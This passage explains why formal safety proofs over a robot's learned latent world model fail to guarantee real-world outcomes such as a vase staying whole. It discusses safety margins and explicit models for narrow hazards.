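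An opaque latent model makes that difficult. A specification might require the vase to stay whole, but no labelled part of the latent state represents the vase. A verifier could prove that a classifier's output stays above zero for a whole set of latent states, but this would guarantee that the real vase stays whole only if the encoder and predictor are right about it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the approximate $V$ can all affect it.

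According to Mootz and colleagues, extending a proof from latent states to the real world requires one safety margin for errors in the predicted dynamics and another for different real situations that share a latent state. Suppose one latent state covers positions from 5 to 30 cm away from the vase, and the proof treats them all as 30 cm. The second margin must then be 25 cm. If the encoder ignores the vase's position, that margin may have to be as wide as the room, which would leave the robot unable to move. Calculating either margin also requires the true state, which a latent model is meant to do without.

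A designer could still write an explicit model for a narrow hazard, such as the robot's stopping distance from objects on a map, and use the latent model only to propose routes. If the map and the robot's position were accurate, a proof based on the explicit model would cover collisions with the mapped objects, but not with a vase that someone put down after the map was made.
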